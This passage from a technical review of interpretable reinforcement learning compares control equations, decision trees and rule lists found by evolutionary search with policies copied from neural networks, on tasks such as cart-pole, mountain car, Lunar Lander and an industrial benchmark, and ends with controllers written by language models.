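| Child | $5\theta+(\omega+v)$ | 5, ×, θ, +, ω, +, v | 7 |
| Child | $x/2$ | x, ÷, 2 | 4 |

The total stays at 11 because crossover only moves symbols around. The first child responds to the pole's lean, its rotation and the cart's motion. The second doesn't respond to the pole at all, so the pole will soon fall and this child is unlikely to have offspring.

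The program selects each parent by tournament, drawing three equations at random and picking the best. In Hein and colleagues' set-up, crossover supplies 45% of each new generation and unchanged tournament winners supply 5%. Another 10% are simplified equations, in which the program has replaced $2+3$ with $5$, for example. This saves two points and makes room for more useful symbols, since no tree may be more than five levels deep. A further 10% come from mutation, which changes only the constants. It might replace a 5 with a random number, usually within about 0.5 of it, and it keeps the change only if the score improves.

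The remaining 30% are new random equations. That is a high share, but smaller populations running for more generations often settled too early on a mediocre equation.

A run returns the best equation at each level of complexity. These equations form a Pareto front, in which a better score always requires more symbols. An engineer can then decide how much extra return justifies a longer equation.

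### The same search with two scores

In the return-based search, the program ran every equation on the world model from a fixed set of starting states (1,000 for mountain car and cart-pole). For the copying search, Hein and colleagues first trained a neural policy on the same world model. They let the policy control the model, recorded 70,000 to 100,000 of its decisions, and had the program minimise the difference between each equation's output and the network's action.

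Both searches ran for 1,000 generations, and on every task the copying search had ten times as many equations per generation as the reward search, so a shortage of candidates doesn't explain why copying did worse. The researchers then tested all the policies on the original simulators, which stood in for the real system.

The third task was the industrial benchmark, a simulated plant with difficulties like those found in turbines. The controller adjusts velocity, gain and shift to limit fuel consumption and wear while an outside load varies. The effects are noisy and delayed, and some of the state is hidden. To compensate, the controller uses six readings from each of the last 30 steps, or 180 numbers.

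The table summarises ten runs of each search per task. A penalty is a return with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| | Mountain car | Cart-pole | Industrial benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural policy's complexity | 1,581 | 2,471 | 43,617 |
| Neural policy's penalty on the model | 41.0 | 27.1 | 165.5 |
| Evolved equations on the model (median) | 41.8 from 5 points up | 27.5 or less from 13 points up | worse than the network |
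| Evolved equations on the real dynamics | slightly better than the copies | better than the network from 11 points up | better than the network from 11 points up |
| Copied equations on the real dynamics | nearly as good as the evolved ones | clearly worse and more variable | complete breakdown |

On mountain car, the difference between 41.0 and 41.8 is about two time steps on a climb of about 63. The one-symbol rule from the first section already gets the car to the top, so longer equations only get it there sooner. Hein (2019) mentions in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Policies by Evolutionary Computation* that one way to save time is to stop backing up the left-hand slope a little earlier.

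On cart-pole, the ten return-based runs found nearly the same equations, with the same variables and nearly the same ratios between the coefficients. The equations often differed only by an overall factor. The budget of 13 points makes sense because it is exactly enough for a weighted sum of all four readings with one weight left at 1. The copying runs produced much more varied equations. Hein and colleagues suspect this is because the network's output was highly non-linear and therefore hard to fit with a short formula.

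(The cart-pole penalties are on an odd scale. With the published rewards and discount factor, a policy that fails immediately would score about 32, which would make 27.1 a disaster. Hein's thesis has penalties between about 2 and 3 on the same task and counts anything up to 5 as a success, so the article's rewards were probably ten times as large as the ones it prints. The ranking isn't affected.)

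The industrial result is the most surprising because its 11 points cover three equations, one for each setting. Slightly longer policies, with 21 to 29 points, again had a lot in common across independent runs. For instance, the equation for the shift was always a weighted sum of the load and the shift's value two to four steps earlier.

### Why the equations beat the network

The network usually did better than the equations on the world model but worse on the real dynamics. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted. Its hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights let it learn to exploit errors in the world model, while an equation with only a few symbols had little capacity to do so.

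Another experiment in Hein's thesis supports the same conclusion. It used a cart-pole world model to optimise policies made of fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. Adding rules reliably improved the score on the model but not on the real dynamics.

The explanation is plausible, but the real-dynamics trials changed the starting states as well as the dynamics, so the network may have overfitted to the training starts rather than to the model's errors. Running the policies on the model from the new starting states would have separated the two possibilities. Neither kind of overfitting can explain why the network's copies failed on the industrial benchmark, because the network itself still worked there.

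### How a small error drops the pole

A made-up balancing task shows what can go wrong. Let $\theta$ be the pole's lean in degrees and $u$ the correction, with

$$\theta_{t+1}=1.2\,\theta_t-u_t.$$

Without a correction, the lean grows by 20% per step. The teacher uses $u=0.3\,\theta$, so the lean shrinks by 10% per step. Suppose the search has to choose between two equations:

| Equation | Error at a lean of 1° | Lean after one step, from 1° | Result |
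|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, $u=0.3\,\theta$ | 0 | 0.90° | balances |
| Student, $u=0.15\,\theta$ | 0.15 | 1.05° | passes 12° after 51 steps |
| Student, $u=0.5\,\theta$ | 0.20 | 0.70° | balances faster than the teacher |

Selecting the equation by regression gives $0.15\,\theta$, because its output is closer to the teacher's, while selecting by return gives $0.5\,\theta$. Squared error penalizes corrections that are too weak in the same way as those that are too strong, but only the weak ones let the pole fall.

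The teacher's skill also makes the problem harder to detect. Starting from 1°, the teacher brings the lean below 0.1° within 22 steps, so most recorded actions are close to zero and almost any equation that outputs small numbers fits them well. The bad student's root-mean-square error over 100 recorded steps is only 0.034.

Small errors can also do more harm in the industrial benchmark because its actions are changes to the settings, and these changes add up. An output of 1 raises the gain by 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. If an equation's output for the gain is too high by just 0.05 at every step, and nothing in the equation corrects the drift, the gain rises by an extra 50 in 100 steps, or half its range. Small errors matter much less in mountain car, where a slightly wrong push usually only delays the car. This difference fits the order of the results, though Hein and colleagues didn't test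 these mechanisms directly.

### Would new states have saved the copies?

The copying search used only states that the network had reached. Hein and colleagues didn't use DAgger, which also labels the states that the student reaches, so part of the gap could be due to the familiar weakness of behavioural cloning. In the example above, though, adding states would not change which equation regression selects, because the error of $0.15\,\theta$ is smaller than that of $0.5\,\theta$ at every lean.

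Acero and Li (2024) provide a better test in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*. They copied networks that controlled a four-legged robot's gaits, using a variant of DAgger in which teacher and student took turns within each episode. The teacher took every step at first, but its share fell to one in eight. The students were either sets of equations or boosted models, which add up many small trees or lookup tables.

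The boosted models reproduced 95% to 99% of the variance in the teacher's actions and walked on their own for the whole test. The equations reproduced only 66% to 73%, and without the teacher they walked for no more than a couple of gait cycles. When the teacher took every second step, however, the equations generally did as well as the other students, presumably because the teacher corrected their errors before they could build up. Training on the teacher's labels for states the students visited was therefore enough for the boosted models to walk alone, but not for the equations. The search for equations was short, and the training data never included a student acting entirely alone, so these results aren't the best that DAgger could do.

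*What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) fits an equation to a network that decides how much of a share to hold as protection against an option's price moves. The equation only has to correct the textbook Black–Scholes formula, and the fitting data include states chosen in advance to lie off the network's usual path. The resulting formulas often kept the network's advantage over the textbook rule, but they weren't better than the network in every case.

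*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that the objective itself matters. The task was to swing up a pendulum and keep it upright. Cyranka et al. fitted an equation to a neural network's actions on states from its whole training history, which includes its clumsy early attempts and so covers many more states than a competent controller would visit. The equation still had an average return of −1,061, compared with the network's −149. Keeping the equation's form but tuning its coefficients for return raised the average to −165, which shows that regression had found a usable form but bad coefficients.

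For cart-pole, new states might well have narrowed the gap that Hein and colleagues found, as they did for trees in earlier sections. I expect they would have helped less on the industrial benchmark, where producing a short equation also requires picking out the few useful readings among 180.

### A network that writes equations

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela et al., 2021) uses a neural network to generate equations instead of evolving them. The network produces an equation one symbol at a time, and each choice depends on the symbols before it. The finished equation then acts as the policy in the environment, and its return is the network's reward. Reinforcement learning makes the symbols of successful equations more likely. After training, the equation controls the system without the network.

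Because a user needs only one good equation, Landajuela and colleagues train the network with a "risk-seeking" policy gradient, using only the best equations in each batch. An ordinary policy gradient would instead raise the average return of all the equations the network generates.

Robots with several joints need one equation per joint, and searching for all the equations together multiplies the possibilities. The method avoids this through anchoring, in which a trained neural network controls every joint at first. The search finds an equation for one joint while the network handles the others, then fixes that equation and moves on to the next joint, until every joint has an equation. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem in the control of mobile-phone networks. It copies each part of the action separately and in parallel, and then a separate module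 enforces any constraints that link the parts.

On eight benchmark tasks, the equations had a better average rank and a better average normalised return than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms. For the pendulum, the method found

$$a=-7.08\sin\theta-\frac{13.39\sin\theta+3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta}+0.27,$$

where $a$ is the torque and $\theta=0$ is upright. Leaving aside the sine and cosine, which the task supplies as inputs, this scores 16 points on Hein and colleagues' scale.

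The equation's behaviour depends mostly on the division by $\cos\theta$. Near the top, the cosine is close to 1, so the torque opposes both the lean and the rotation. Near the bottom, it is close to −1, which reverses the sign of the fraction, so the torque acts in the direction of the rotation and builds up the swing. A weighted sum of the inputs couldn't both oppose the rotation near the top and add to it near the bottom. The tuned equation that Cyranka and colleagues obtained multiplies by $\cos\theta$ instead of dividing by it, and the sign changes in the same way.

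Evolutionary search scores each equation by its return, so it avoids what *S-REINFORCE* (2023) calls an "objective mismatch". *S-REINFORCE* is a compromise between evolving equations for reward and fitting them to a neural network. It fits equations to a neural policy while the policy is still learning, so the equations don't depend on one fixed teacher. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) instead trains equations by gradient, using a network whose units are operations such as multiplication. A neural policy guides this network because the network may explore poorly on its own.

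### Equations that depend on their simulator

A high return in one simulator can hide a fragile policy. Simulators advance in small time steps, and there are several rules for computing the next state. The standard pendulum updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the angle. The explicit Euler rule uses the old velocity for the angle. Cyranka and colleagues switched from the first rule to the second and left the policies unchanged:

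| Policy | Return with the training rule | Return with explicit Euler |
|---|---|---|
| Landajuela and colleagues' equation | −150 | −703 |
| Copied equation, tuned by an evolutionary method | −165 | −659 |
| Copied equation, tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |
| Small network with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Large network | −149 | −138 |

They also proved, using computer arithmetic that tracks rounding errors, that under explicit Euler the first equation has an orbit on which the pendulum circulates forever instead of settling upright. The gradient-tuned equation has such an orbit even under the integration rule it was tuned on. An average over random starts can easily miss these cases.

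Cyranka and colleagues conclude that policies with more parameters are more robust, which is nearly the opposite of Hein and colleagues' finding. But Hein and colleagues moved policies from an imperfect learned model of a system to the system itself, while Cyranka and colleagues altered the simulated physics, so neither result supports a general rule that short equations transfer better or worse. Scoring each candidate under several update rules would be a sensible precaution and requires no change to the search itself.

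Some evidence from hardware is encouraging. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) learned an equation using only recordings of people playing with a physical cart-pole, and the equation balanced the real pole at the first attempt. TH Köln's talk notice *Interpretable Control for Industrial Systems by Genetic Programming* also lists traffic lights and wind turbines among the method's applications. It describes the method's performance as very often on a par with that of unreadable policies, but gives no figures.

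### Copying in 2025 and 2026

Copying remains popular because it is quick. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), which looks for learning rules rather than controllers, recommends it over running every candidate for that reason. Some researchers also still measure success by agreement with the teacher. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), for example, defines the best readable policy for a simulated creature as the one that most often chooses the same action as the creature's network.

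Researchers who fit equations to a neural network also have to pick one from the Pareto front, and they disagree about how. The 2025 study of learning rules got better results from the equation with the lowest error than from the one chosen by the software's default rule, which trades error against length. *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026), which distils a policy for speeding up algebra software, uses such a trade-off, but only among equations whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. Where test runs are practical, measuring the return of every equation on the front is safer than either rule, and a front usually has only a few dozen equations.

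Copying a neural network can work well when the underlying rule is simple. In *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), equations derived from a network sometimes scored higher than the network, especially in games like Pong, where the paddle just has to go where the ball is heading. The equations followed different trajectories from the network's, so they didn't succeed by matching it closely.

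Researchers can also study a trained network and write a rule themselves, instead of fitting one to the network's outputs. *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained networks to adjust the settings of an optimisation algorithm as it runs. After studying what the networks did, the researchers wrote a short rule by hand and refined it with an automatic tuning program. Both the handwritten and the tuned rule consistently beat all existing baselines, on problems with up to 40,000 variables.

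## Evolving decision trees, alone and with learned parts

Evolution can produce decision trees as well as equations, but a new test near the root of a tree may be useful only if the actions in the leaves below it change too. In 2020, Custode and Iacca therefore used evolution to build only the tests, and had each candidate tree learn its leaf actions by Q-learning while it played.

### From a string of numbers to a tree

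Grammatical evolution produces the tests. Each candidate is a list of whole numbers, which a grammar translates into a tree. *Rule-based Evolutionary Bayesian Learning* (2022) describes the technique's three parts as a grammar, an objective to minimise and a population-based search.

In Custode and Iacca's cart-pole grammar, a tree is a test with two branches. A test consists of one of the four features, a comparison and a threshold from the set allowed for that feature. Each branch leads to a leaf or another test. Whenever the grammar offers a choice, the program divides the next number in the list by the number of options and uses the remainder to pick one, counting from zero.

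Take a made-up list that begins 47, 18, 595, 21, 306, 90, 212, 8, 54, 36:

| Number | Choice | Options | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | feature at the root | 4 | 3 | $\omega$ |
| 18 | comparison | 2 | 0 | less than |
| 595 | threshold | 168 | 91 | $-0.836+0.91=0.074$ |
| 21 | root's "yes" branch | 2 | 1 | another test |
| 306 | feature | 4 | 2 | $\theta$ |
| 90 | comparison | 2 | 0 | less than |
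| 212 | threshold | 84 | 44 | $-0.418+0.44=0.022$ |
| 8 | "yes" branch of this test | 2 | 0 | leaf |
| 54 | "no" branch of this test | 2 | 0 | leaf |
| 36 | root's "no" branch | 2 | 0 | leaf |

These are the tests of the axis-aligned cart-pole tree in the first section. A full list has 1,024 numbers, and the other 1,014 have no effect on this tree.

The tree's leaves still have no actions. Each leaf receives a random value between −1 and 1 for "left" and another for "right", and the tree plays ten episodes. At each step it takes the action with the higher value 95% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Q-learning then moves the value of the chosen action a thousandth of the way towards the reward plus the discounted best value in the next leaf. The candidate's fitness is its average return over the ten episodes. This candidate is a perfect controller if its three leaves end up with "left",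 "right" and "right".

To make a child, the program gives each number in the list a 10% chance of being replaced. The effect depends on which number changes. Replacing 595 with 596 only moves a threshold from 0.074 to 0.084. Replacing 21 with 20 turns the root's "yes" branch into a leaf. The program then uses 306 for the "no" branch, which also becomes a leaf, and the tree shrinks to a single test. A child inherits the numbers but not the learned values, so it has to learn its actions afresh. It replaces its parent only if it scores higher.

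After the last generation, the program plays 100 more episodes with the best tree, deletes the nodes not visited in those episodes and merges neighbouring leaves with the same action.

### What the learning adds

Custode and Iacca also ran evolution alone, with the leaf actions included in the grammar. The table shows how many of the ten runs produced a final tree that solved the task in 100 new episodes. Solving a task means an average score of at least 475 on cart-pole, −110 on mountain car or 200 on Lunar Lander.

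| Task and tests | With Q-learning | Evolution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, axis-aligned | 10 | 5 |
| Cart-pole, oblique | 9 | 10 |
| Mountain car, axis-aligned | 7 | 5 |
| Mountain car, oblique | 4 | 8 |
| Lunar Lander, oblique | 10 | 6 |

The trees were small, and nine of the ten axis-aligned cart-pole trees had only two or three tests. The best mountain-car tree averaged a score of −101.7 with six tests, and the best Lunar Lander tree averaged 272 with four oblique tests. Custode and Iacca found no settings that gave good axis-aligned trees for Lunar Lander.

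Q-learning made a statistically significant difference on Lunar Lander and for axis-aligned cart-pole trees. Learning probably explains the difference on Lunar Lander, where the leaf values start at zero and each candidate can learn for up to 1,000 episodes. It is a less convincing explanation on cart-pole, where every step earns 1. Almost every update therefore raises the value of the action just taken, and the action with the higher random starting value usually stays ahead, so ten episodes mostly test a random assignment of actions. The 5% of random pushes may matter more, because they force a tree to recover from states that it wouldn't otherwise reach. Trees from evolution alone all scored 500 in training but averaged 471 in new episodes.

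On mountain car, every step gives a reward of −1, so updates lower the value of the current action until another action has a higher value. In each of two oblique trees, one leaf finished training with two nearly equal action values, and a late update had changed the leaf's action. Both trees scored −200 in testing, the worst possible result. Undoing the change raised their scores to −107.5 and −112.6.

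Da Costa also objects that learning the leaves by Q-learning can favour trees that are larger than necessary. A tree sometimes needs more leaves to learn the optimal policy than to represent it, because Q-learning in the leaves has the same hidden-state problem as in the four-state grid world.

### Starting from a copied tree

Da Costa's own method, which he and his colleagues published in 2024, has no learned parts. It evolves complete axis-aligned trees by editing them directly. An edit can insert a test, cut a branch back to a leaf, shift a threshold or change an action. One branch can grow while another shrinks, so nobody has to choose the tree's depth or shape in advance. The fitness of a tree $M$ is

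$$F(M)=\text{mean return}-\text{standard deviation}-\alpha\,|M|,$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from 100 episodes and $|M|$ is the number of nodes. A node count has no useful derivative, but evolution only has to subtract it.

On mountain car, with $\alpha=0.1$, da Costa's best nine-node trees averaged about −102.8 with a standard deviation of 0.7, for a fitness of −104.4. Custode and Iacca's 13-node tree had a slightly better average of −101.7, but its standard deviation of 3.0 and four extra nodes lower its fitness to −106.1.

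Da Costa compared three starting populations. The first contained only random trees of depth 3. The second also included a tree trained with DAgger and CART to copy a neural network. The third was like the second, except that the copied tree was first pruned with Reward Pruning. This procedure works from the bottom of the tree up, replacing a test with one of its two branches and keeping the change if either the fitness or the share of successful episodes does not fall. The table gives averages over 50 runs. An episode succeeds if it scores above −110 on mountain car or above 200 on Lunar Lander.

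| Task | Start | Return | Successful episodes | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | (teacher network) | −113.0 | 39% | – |
| | random | −113.0 | 28% | 7.4 |
| | copied | −106.3 | 74% | 7.0 |
| | copied and pruned | −106.7 | 74% | 7.1 |
| Lunar Lander | (teacher network) | 254.3 | 97% | – |
| | random | −52.4 | 0% | 5.8 |
| | copied | 242.1 | 92% | 278.8 |
| | copied and pruned | 223.5 | 84% | 50.0 |

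The mountain-car trees did much better than the network they initially copied. Evolution selects for return, so a mediocre teacher affects only where the search begins. Starting from a copy made a good result more likely but didn't improve the best result. All three starts produced a nine-node tree that succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes, and both copied starts also produced seven-node trees that did so.

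On Lunar Lander, whether evolution produced a tree that could land depended on the starting tree, probably partly because of the fitness function. With $\alpha=2$, the average tree from a random start has a fitness of about −96 and the average tree from the unpruned copy has about −371, so a six-node tree that never lands safely scores higher than a 279-node tree that usually does. When evolution started from random trees of 15 nodes, it could raise fitness by deleting nodes without getting any closer to landing. When it started from a copy, the average return hardly changed over the generations and evolution raised fitness mainly by removing nodes, so the landing skill came from imitation.

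The best tree from the pruned start had 37 nodes, averaged a score of 237.7 and succeeded in 91% of episodes. In Panda and colleagues' experiments, VIPER with axis-aligned tests needed more than 1,300 leaves to score above 200. If the two set-ups are comparable, most of those leaves reproduced details of the teacher's policy that the task did not require. Parts of the 37-node tree are also readable. Its root tests whether one leg touches the ground, and separate branches handle touchdown, slowing the fall and levelling the craft. But a single axis-aligned test can check only one leg, so to treat the legs alike, the tree would need a second test and a copy of the whole touchdown branch.

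A third task was to decide each day how much nitrogen to put on a simulated maize field, given 12 readings of the weather, soil and plants. The best tree had five nodes and succeeded in 83% of seasons, compared with 80% for its neural teacher. Of the readings, it uses only the growth stage of the maize, and it adds about 14 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a day during one early stage and almost nothing at other times.

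Without the size penalty, Da Costa's mountain-car trees averaged 22 to 25 nodes instead of about seven. Evolutionary researchers call this growth bloat. It happens because a useless test doesn't lower the return, so selection doesn't remove it. The case for the standard-deviation term is weaker. Da Costa credits it with raising the success rate, but when average return was the only criterion, success rose from 28% to 45% for the random start and from 74% to 81% for the copied start, while it fell from 74% to 59% for the pruned start.

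Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, had earlier combined the same two objectives. They evolved a tree to copy a network, kept only its top part, and then tuned the numbers in that part for reward. Their trees are small because each test can be a complicated formula. One of the two tests in their copied mountain-car tree is

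$$\left|0.96-\frac{0.63}{\hat x^2}+\frac{0.28}{\hat v}-0.22\,\hat x\hat v\right|\le0.36,$$

where the hats mark rescaled features. The tree disagrees with its teacher in about 8% of states but still gets the car to the top in 99.8% of episodes. With tests like this, a low node count says little about how easy a tree is to read.

### Outsourcing and scheduling

In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, Genetti, Longobardi and Iacca (2025) tried Custode and Iacca's method on two business problems. They gave each search method 5,000 simulator runs and repeated each experiment ten times.

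In the first problem, a fictional company has 100 orders and must decide which to outsource. An order delivered on time earns 100 and a late one earns 50. Outsourcing costs 30 but guarantees delivery on time, so outsourcing everything would earn 7,000. On one list of orders, the evolved trees earned 7,666 on average, a neural network trained with PPO earned 7,691, and trees from plain genetic programming earned 7,650. None of these differences is statistically significant. A genetic algorithm that made a separate decision for every order earned 7,866, but it would have to be rerun for each new list. The best tree is simple enough for a manager to remember. It outsources any order that needs more than four units of component A.

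The second problem was to schedule production at an Italian maker of laser-cutting machines so that the last order finishes as early as possible. Genetti and colleagues used four generated sets of orders and one set of 345 real orders. The table gives the finishing time for three of these sets (lower is better).

| Method | Generated, all parts arrive early | Generated, spread over a year | Real orders |
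|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest due date first | 462.0 | 482.0 | 1,510 |
| Random search | 452.6 | 518.6 | 2,055 |
| Genetic algorithm | 451.5 | 476.7 | 1,851 |
| PPO network | 451.7 | 478.5 | 1,873 |
| Trees from genetic programming | 451.7 | 475.4 | 1,565 |
| Trees with Q-learning | 454.8 | 489.5 | 1,737 |

Genetti and colleagues conclude that readable trees perform on par with black-box methods and sometimes better. The results support this for genetic programming, but less so for the hybrid with Q-learning, which did worse than genetic programming on all five sets. It also did about half a percent worse than random search on three of them. On the real orders, the hybrid beat the network and the genetic algorithm, but taking the earliest due date first beat every other method. The hybrid's best tree for these orders tests the due date at its root, so it partly reproduces that rule.

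Q-learning may have been a poor use of a small simulation budget, because the search can try fewer trees if each one needs several simulations to learn its leaf actions.

### Rule lists and an archive

*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves ordered lists of rules instead of trees. The policy takes the action of the first rule in the list whose conditions all hold, or a default action if no rule applies. Fitness is the average return over five episodes minus a penalty for each condition.

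A common failure of evolutionary search is premature convergence, in which descendants of one early success take over the population before anything better appears. BASIL guards against this with an archive arranged as a grid, with the number of rules on one axis and the average size of the thresholds on the other. Each cell keeps the fittest list that falls in it, so a new list competes only with similar lists. Ferigo, Custode and Iacca (2023) had already applied this kind of search to trees in *Quality–diversity optimization of decision trees for interpretable reinforcement learning*. The archive protects BASIL only partially, because parents come from the fittest lists in the whole archive. The main experiments don't include a run without the archive, so its contribution is unknown.

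Shahnazari and colleagues compared typical runs with a deep Q-network:

| Task | BASIL return | Conditions | Time | Network return | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 2 | under 4 s | 500 | 63 s |
| Mountain car | −88.7 | 7 | under 40 s | −108.2 | 184 s |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | 7 | under 90 s | −94.2 | 509 s |

The times depend on a fast simulator. Evolving the lists took 5,000 cart-pole episodes (five generations of 200 lists, with five episodes each), whereas the network needed 360.

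The cart-pole list has one rule: push right if $\theta>-0.02$ and $\omega>-0.30$, and otherwise push left. One of da Costa's five-node trees is almost identical, with thresholds of −0.015 and −0.30. Da Costa's repeated runs also found quite different perfect trees of the same size, without using an archive. Some use the cart's velocity instead of the pole's rotation. One holds the pole tilted slightly to the left, another slightly to the right, and a third lets it swing further before correcting. An engineer can choose among them, for instance to avoid depending on an unreliable sensor. Exact solvers and gradient methods normally return a single tree per run.

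The other two lists are longer than they need to be, despite the penalty. The mountain-car list has five rules:

```
if v > 0:                           push right
elif 0.30 < x < 0.60 and v > -0.07: push left
elif x > 0.30:                      push right
elif x < 0.60:                      push left
elif v > -0.03:                     push right
else:                               push left
```

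The program reaches the fourth rule only when $x$ is at most 0.30, so that rule always applies and nothing below it can run. The third rule applies only when the car is high on the right-hand slope and moving left at top speed, which practically never happens. In practice, the program therefore reduces to Hein and colleagues' one-symbol policy.

In the Acrobot list, where the task is to swing up a two-jointed pendulum, five of the seven conditions are redundant. One rule requires a sine to be below −4, which is impossible, another contains the same condition twice, and the last rule has the same action as the default. BASIL stops once it finds a nearly optimal list, which took only seven generations on mountain car, so the penalty had little time to take effect. Redundant rules also make the archive less useful, because their thresholds still count towards a list's position in the grid, and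 two lists with identical behaviour can therefore occupy different cells.

### Lucky scores

The return of da Costa's best Lunar Lander tree had a standard deviation of 72.5 between episodes. An average over 100 episodes is then typically off by about 7 points, and an average over five by about 32. Choosing the tree with the highest average makes the error worse because it favours lucky scores. If 200 equally good trees with this much variation were each run for 100 episodes, the highest average would be about 20 points too high. With five episodes each, it would be about 90 points too high.

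In all ten of Custode and Iacca's Lunar Lander runs, the winning tree scored lower in new episodes than in training, by 9.5 points on average. Their replacement rule makes this worse, because a parent with a lucky score keeps its place until a child beats that score. Noise can also hide the effect of da Costa's size penalty, because removing one test and one leaf from a Lunar Lander tree raises its fitness by 4 points, less than the typical error.

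BASIL's mountain-car score of −88.7 is probably due largely to luck. A one-test tree from Custode and Iacca's runs averaged −119.3 over 100 episodes, and the best policy in their comparison averaged −101.7.

Testing the finalists on new episodes reveals most of these errors, but it doesn't help when a run gets stuck on a mediocre tree. Three of Custode and Iacca's ten axis-aligned runs on mountain car ended with scores between −115 and −118 after 1,000 generations. The usual remedy is to repeat the run with a different random seed. If seven runs in ten succeed, there is a 97% chance that at least one of three runs will succeed.

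More runs still cannot prove that a tree is the best of its size. Da Costa considers it highly likely that five nodes is the minimum for a perfect axis-aligned cart-pole tree, because independent searches keep arriving at that size. Custode and Iacca's grammar has 292 thresholds, which allow only 584 different one-test trees that use both actions, so a program could score them all to settle whether five is the minimum under that grammar. On mountain car, the smallest known axis-aligned tree that succeeds in every test episode shrank from 13 nodes to seven between 2020 and 2024, and nobody has shown that five would be too few.

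## Control programs written by language models and selected by evolution

Evolution as described so far varies its candidates blindly, and only the score shows whether a change helped. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and code, can instead read a controller together with a record of how it failed, and rewrite the part that seems to be at fault. The basic loop is short:

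1. A person describes the task and the meaning of each input, and may add a first controller.
2. The language model writes a controller, usually as a Python function.
3. A simulator runs the function for several episodes and records its score and behaviour.
4. The search program puts some of the best controllers and their results into the next request, and returns to step 2.

The language model's weights stay fixed during evolution. Improvements accumulate in the stored programs and the prompts, and the finished controller runs without the language model.

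Suppose a lunar lander keeps crashing because it brakes too late. Most random mutations will change something other than the braking rule, but a language model can connect the crashes to that rule and raise the height at which braking starts. It can also draw on general knowledge of physics, standard controllers and software libraries. Conventional genetic programming needs a person to list the allowed operators first, whereas a language model can use anything that Python can express. The drawback is that its proposals tend to resemble what engineers usually write.

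### A lander and a racing car

*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents MLES, a system that keeps a pool of 16 programs, each with a one-sentence summary of its idea. MLES prompts a language model to do one of four things: write a new program unlike its parents, write one built on an idea the parents share, repair a parent's logic, or adjust a parent's numbers. The last two prompts include a picture of what the parent did. For Lunar Lander, the picture overlays the craft's successive positions. For Car Racing, the picture is a map of the track with the car's path drawn on it, while the controller itself gets a 96-by-96-pixel image of the road.

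Each search made 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the neural baselines trained for the same number of episodes. The lander score combines return, fuel use and safe landings, and a score above 1 means every landing succeeded. The racing score is the percentage of the track completed. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Policy | Lander, training | Lander, new starts | Racing, training | Racing, new tracks |
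|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Deep Q-network | 1.02 | 0.51 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| PPO network | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Same search without pictures | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

MLES and PPO perform about equally well. The training column for the lander slightly favours the programs, because the search selected them by that score, while the networks learned from the simulator's standard reward. With only five starting positions in training, every learned policy did much worse from new positions.

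The pictures helped most in racing. On one track, a program from the search without pictures completed the course but left the road on the last bend and swerved back, and the score could not reflect this. In a separate test on the lander, Hu and colleagues varied the evidence included in one kind of request to the language model and measured how much the best program improved over two generations. It improved by 1.2% with no record of behaviour, 3.6% with a written list of positions and 4.4% with a picture. With a picture but no instruction to analyse it, the improvement was only 2.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the model some record of behaviour and an instruction to analyse it.

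In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) also used Lunar Lander and gave the model feedback only as text. They compared three search schemes, each with GPT-4o and about 45 requests. Two schemes gave the model little beyond earlier programs and their scores, and reached average returns of 9 and 6. The third added episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task, and reached 67. Because the third scheme also included human hints, it isn't clear how much the feedback alone improved the result.

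With 200 requests, the third scheme produced a 59-line program with an average return of 144, compared with 214 for a PPO network. The program landed in 70% of episodes and the network in 60%. If Guo and colleagues used ten test episodes, as they did for fitness, that difference is one landing. The language model's program was not a strong result even among readable policies, since Da Costa's 37-node tree averaged 238 and succeeded in 91% of episodes.

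### What the search changed

We compare the best MLES lander with the controller it started from. Here $x$ is the horizontal distance from the pad, and $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the horizontal and vertical speeds.

| Part of the program | First controller | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| Target tilt | $0.5x+v_x$, up to 0.4 | $0.5x+0.5v_x$, up to 0.6 |
| Target height | $0.55\lvert x\rvert$ | $0.3\lvert x\rvert+0.7v_y^2$ |
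| Weights on tilt error and rotation | 0.5 and 1.0 | 1.6 and 1.2 |
| Weights on height error and vertical speed | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.3 and 0.4 |
| Thresholds for main and side engines | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.10 and 0.15 |

Nearly all the changes are to numbers. The only new term is $v_y^2$, which raises the target height when the craft falls fast, so the main engine fires sooner. The term makes sense because braking distance grows with the square of speed, and a random search would find it only by chance.

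The first controller mattered a great deal. Without it, GPT-4o-mini's programs reached only 0.67 on the lander, though they still completed 92% of the track in racing. Programs from GPT-5-mini, a newer model, reached 1.01 on the lander and completed 100% of the track without a first controller.

### Fifty-two attempts at rolling steel

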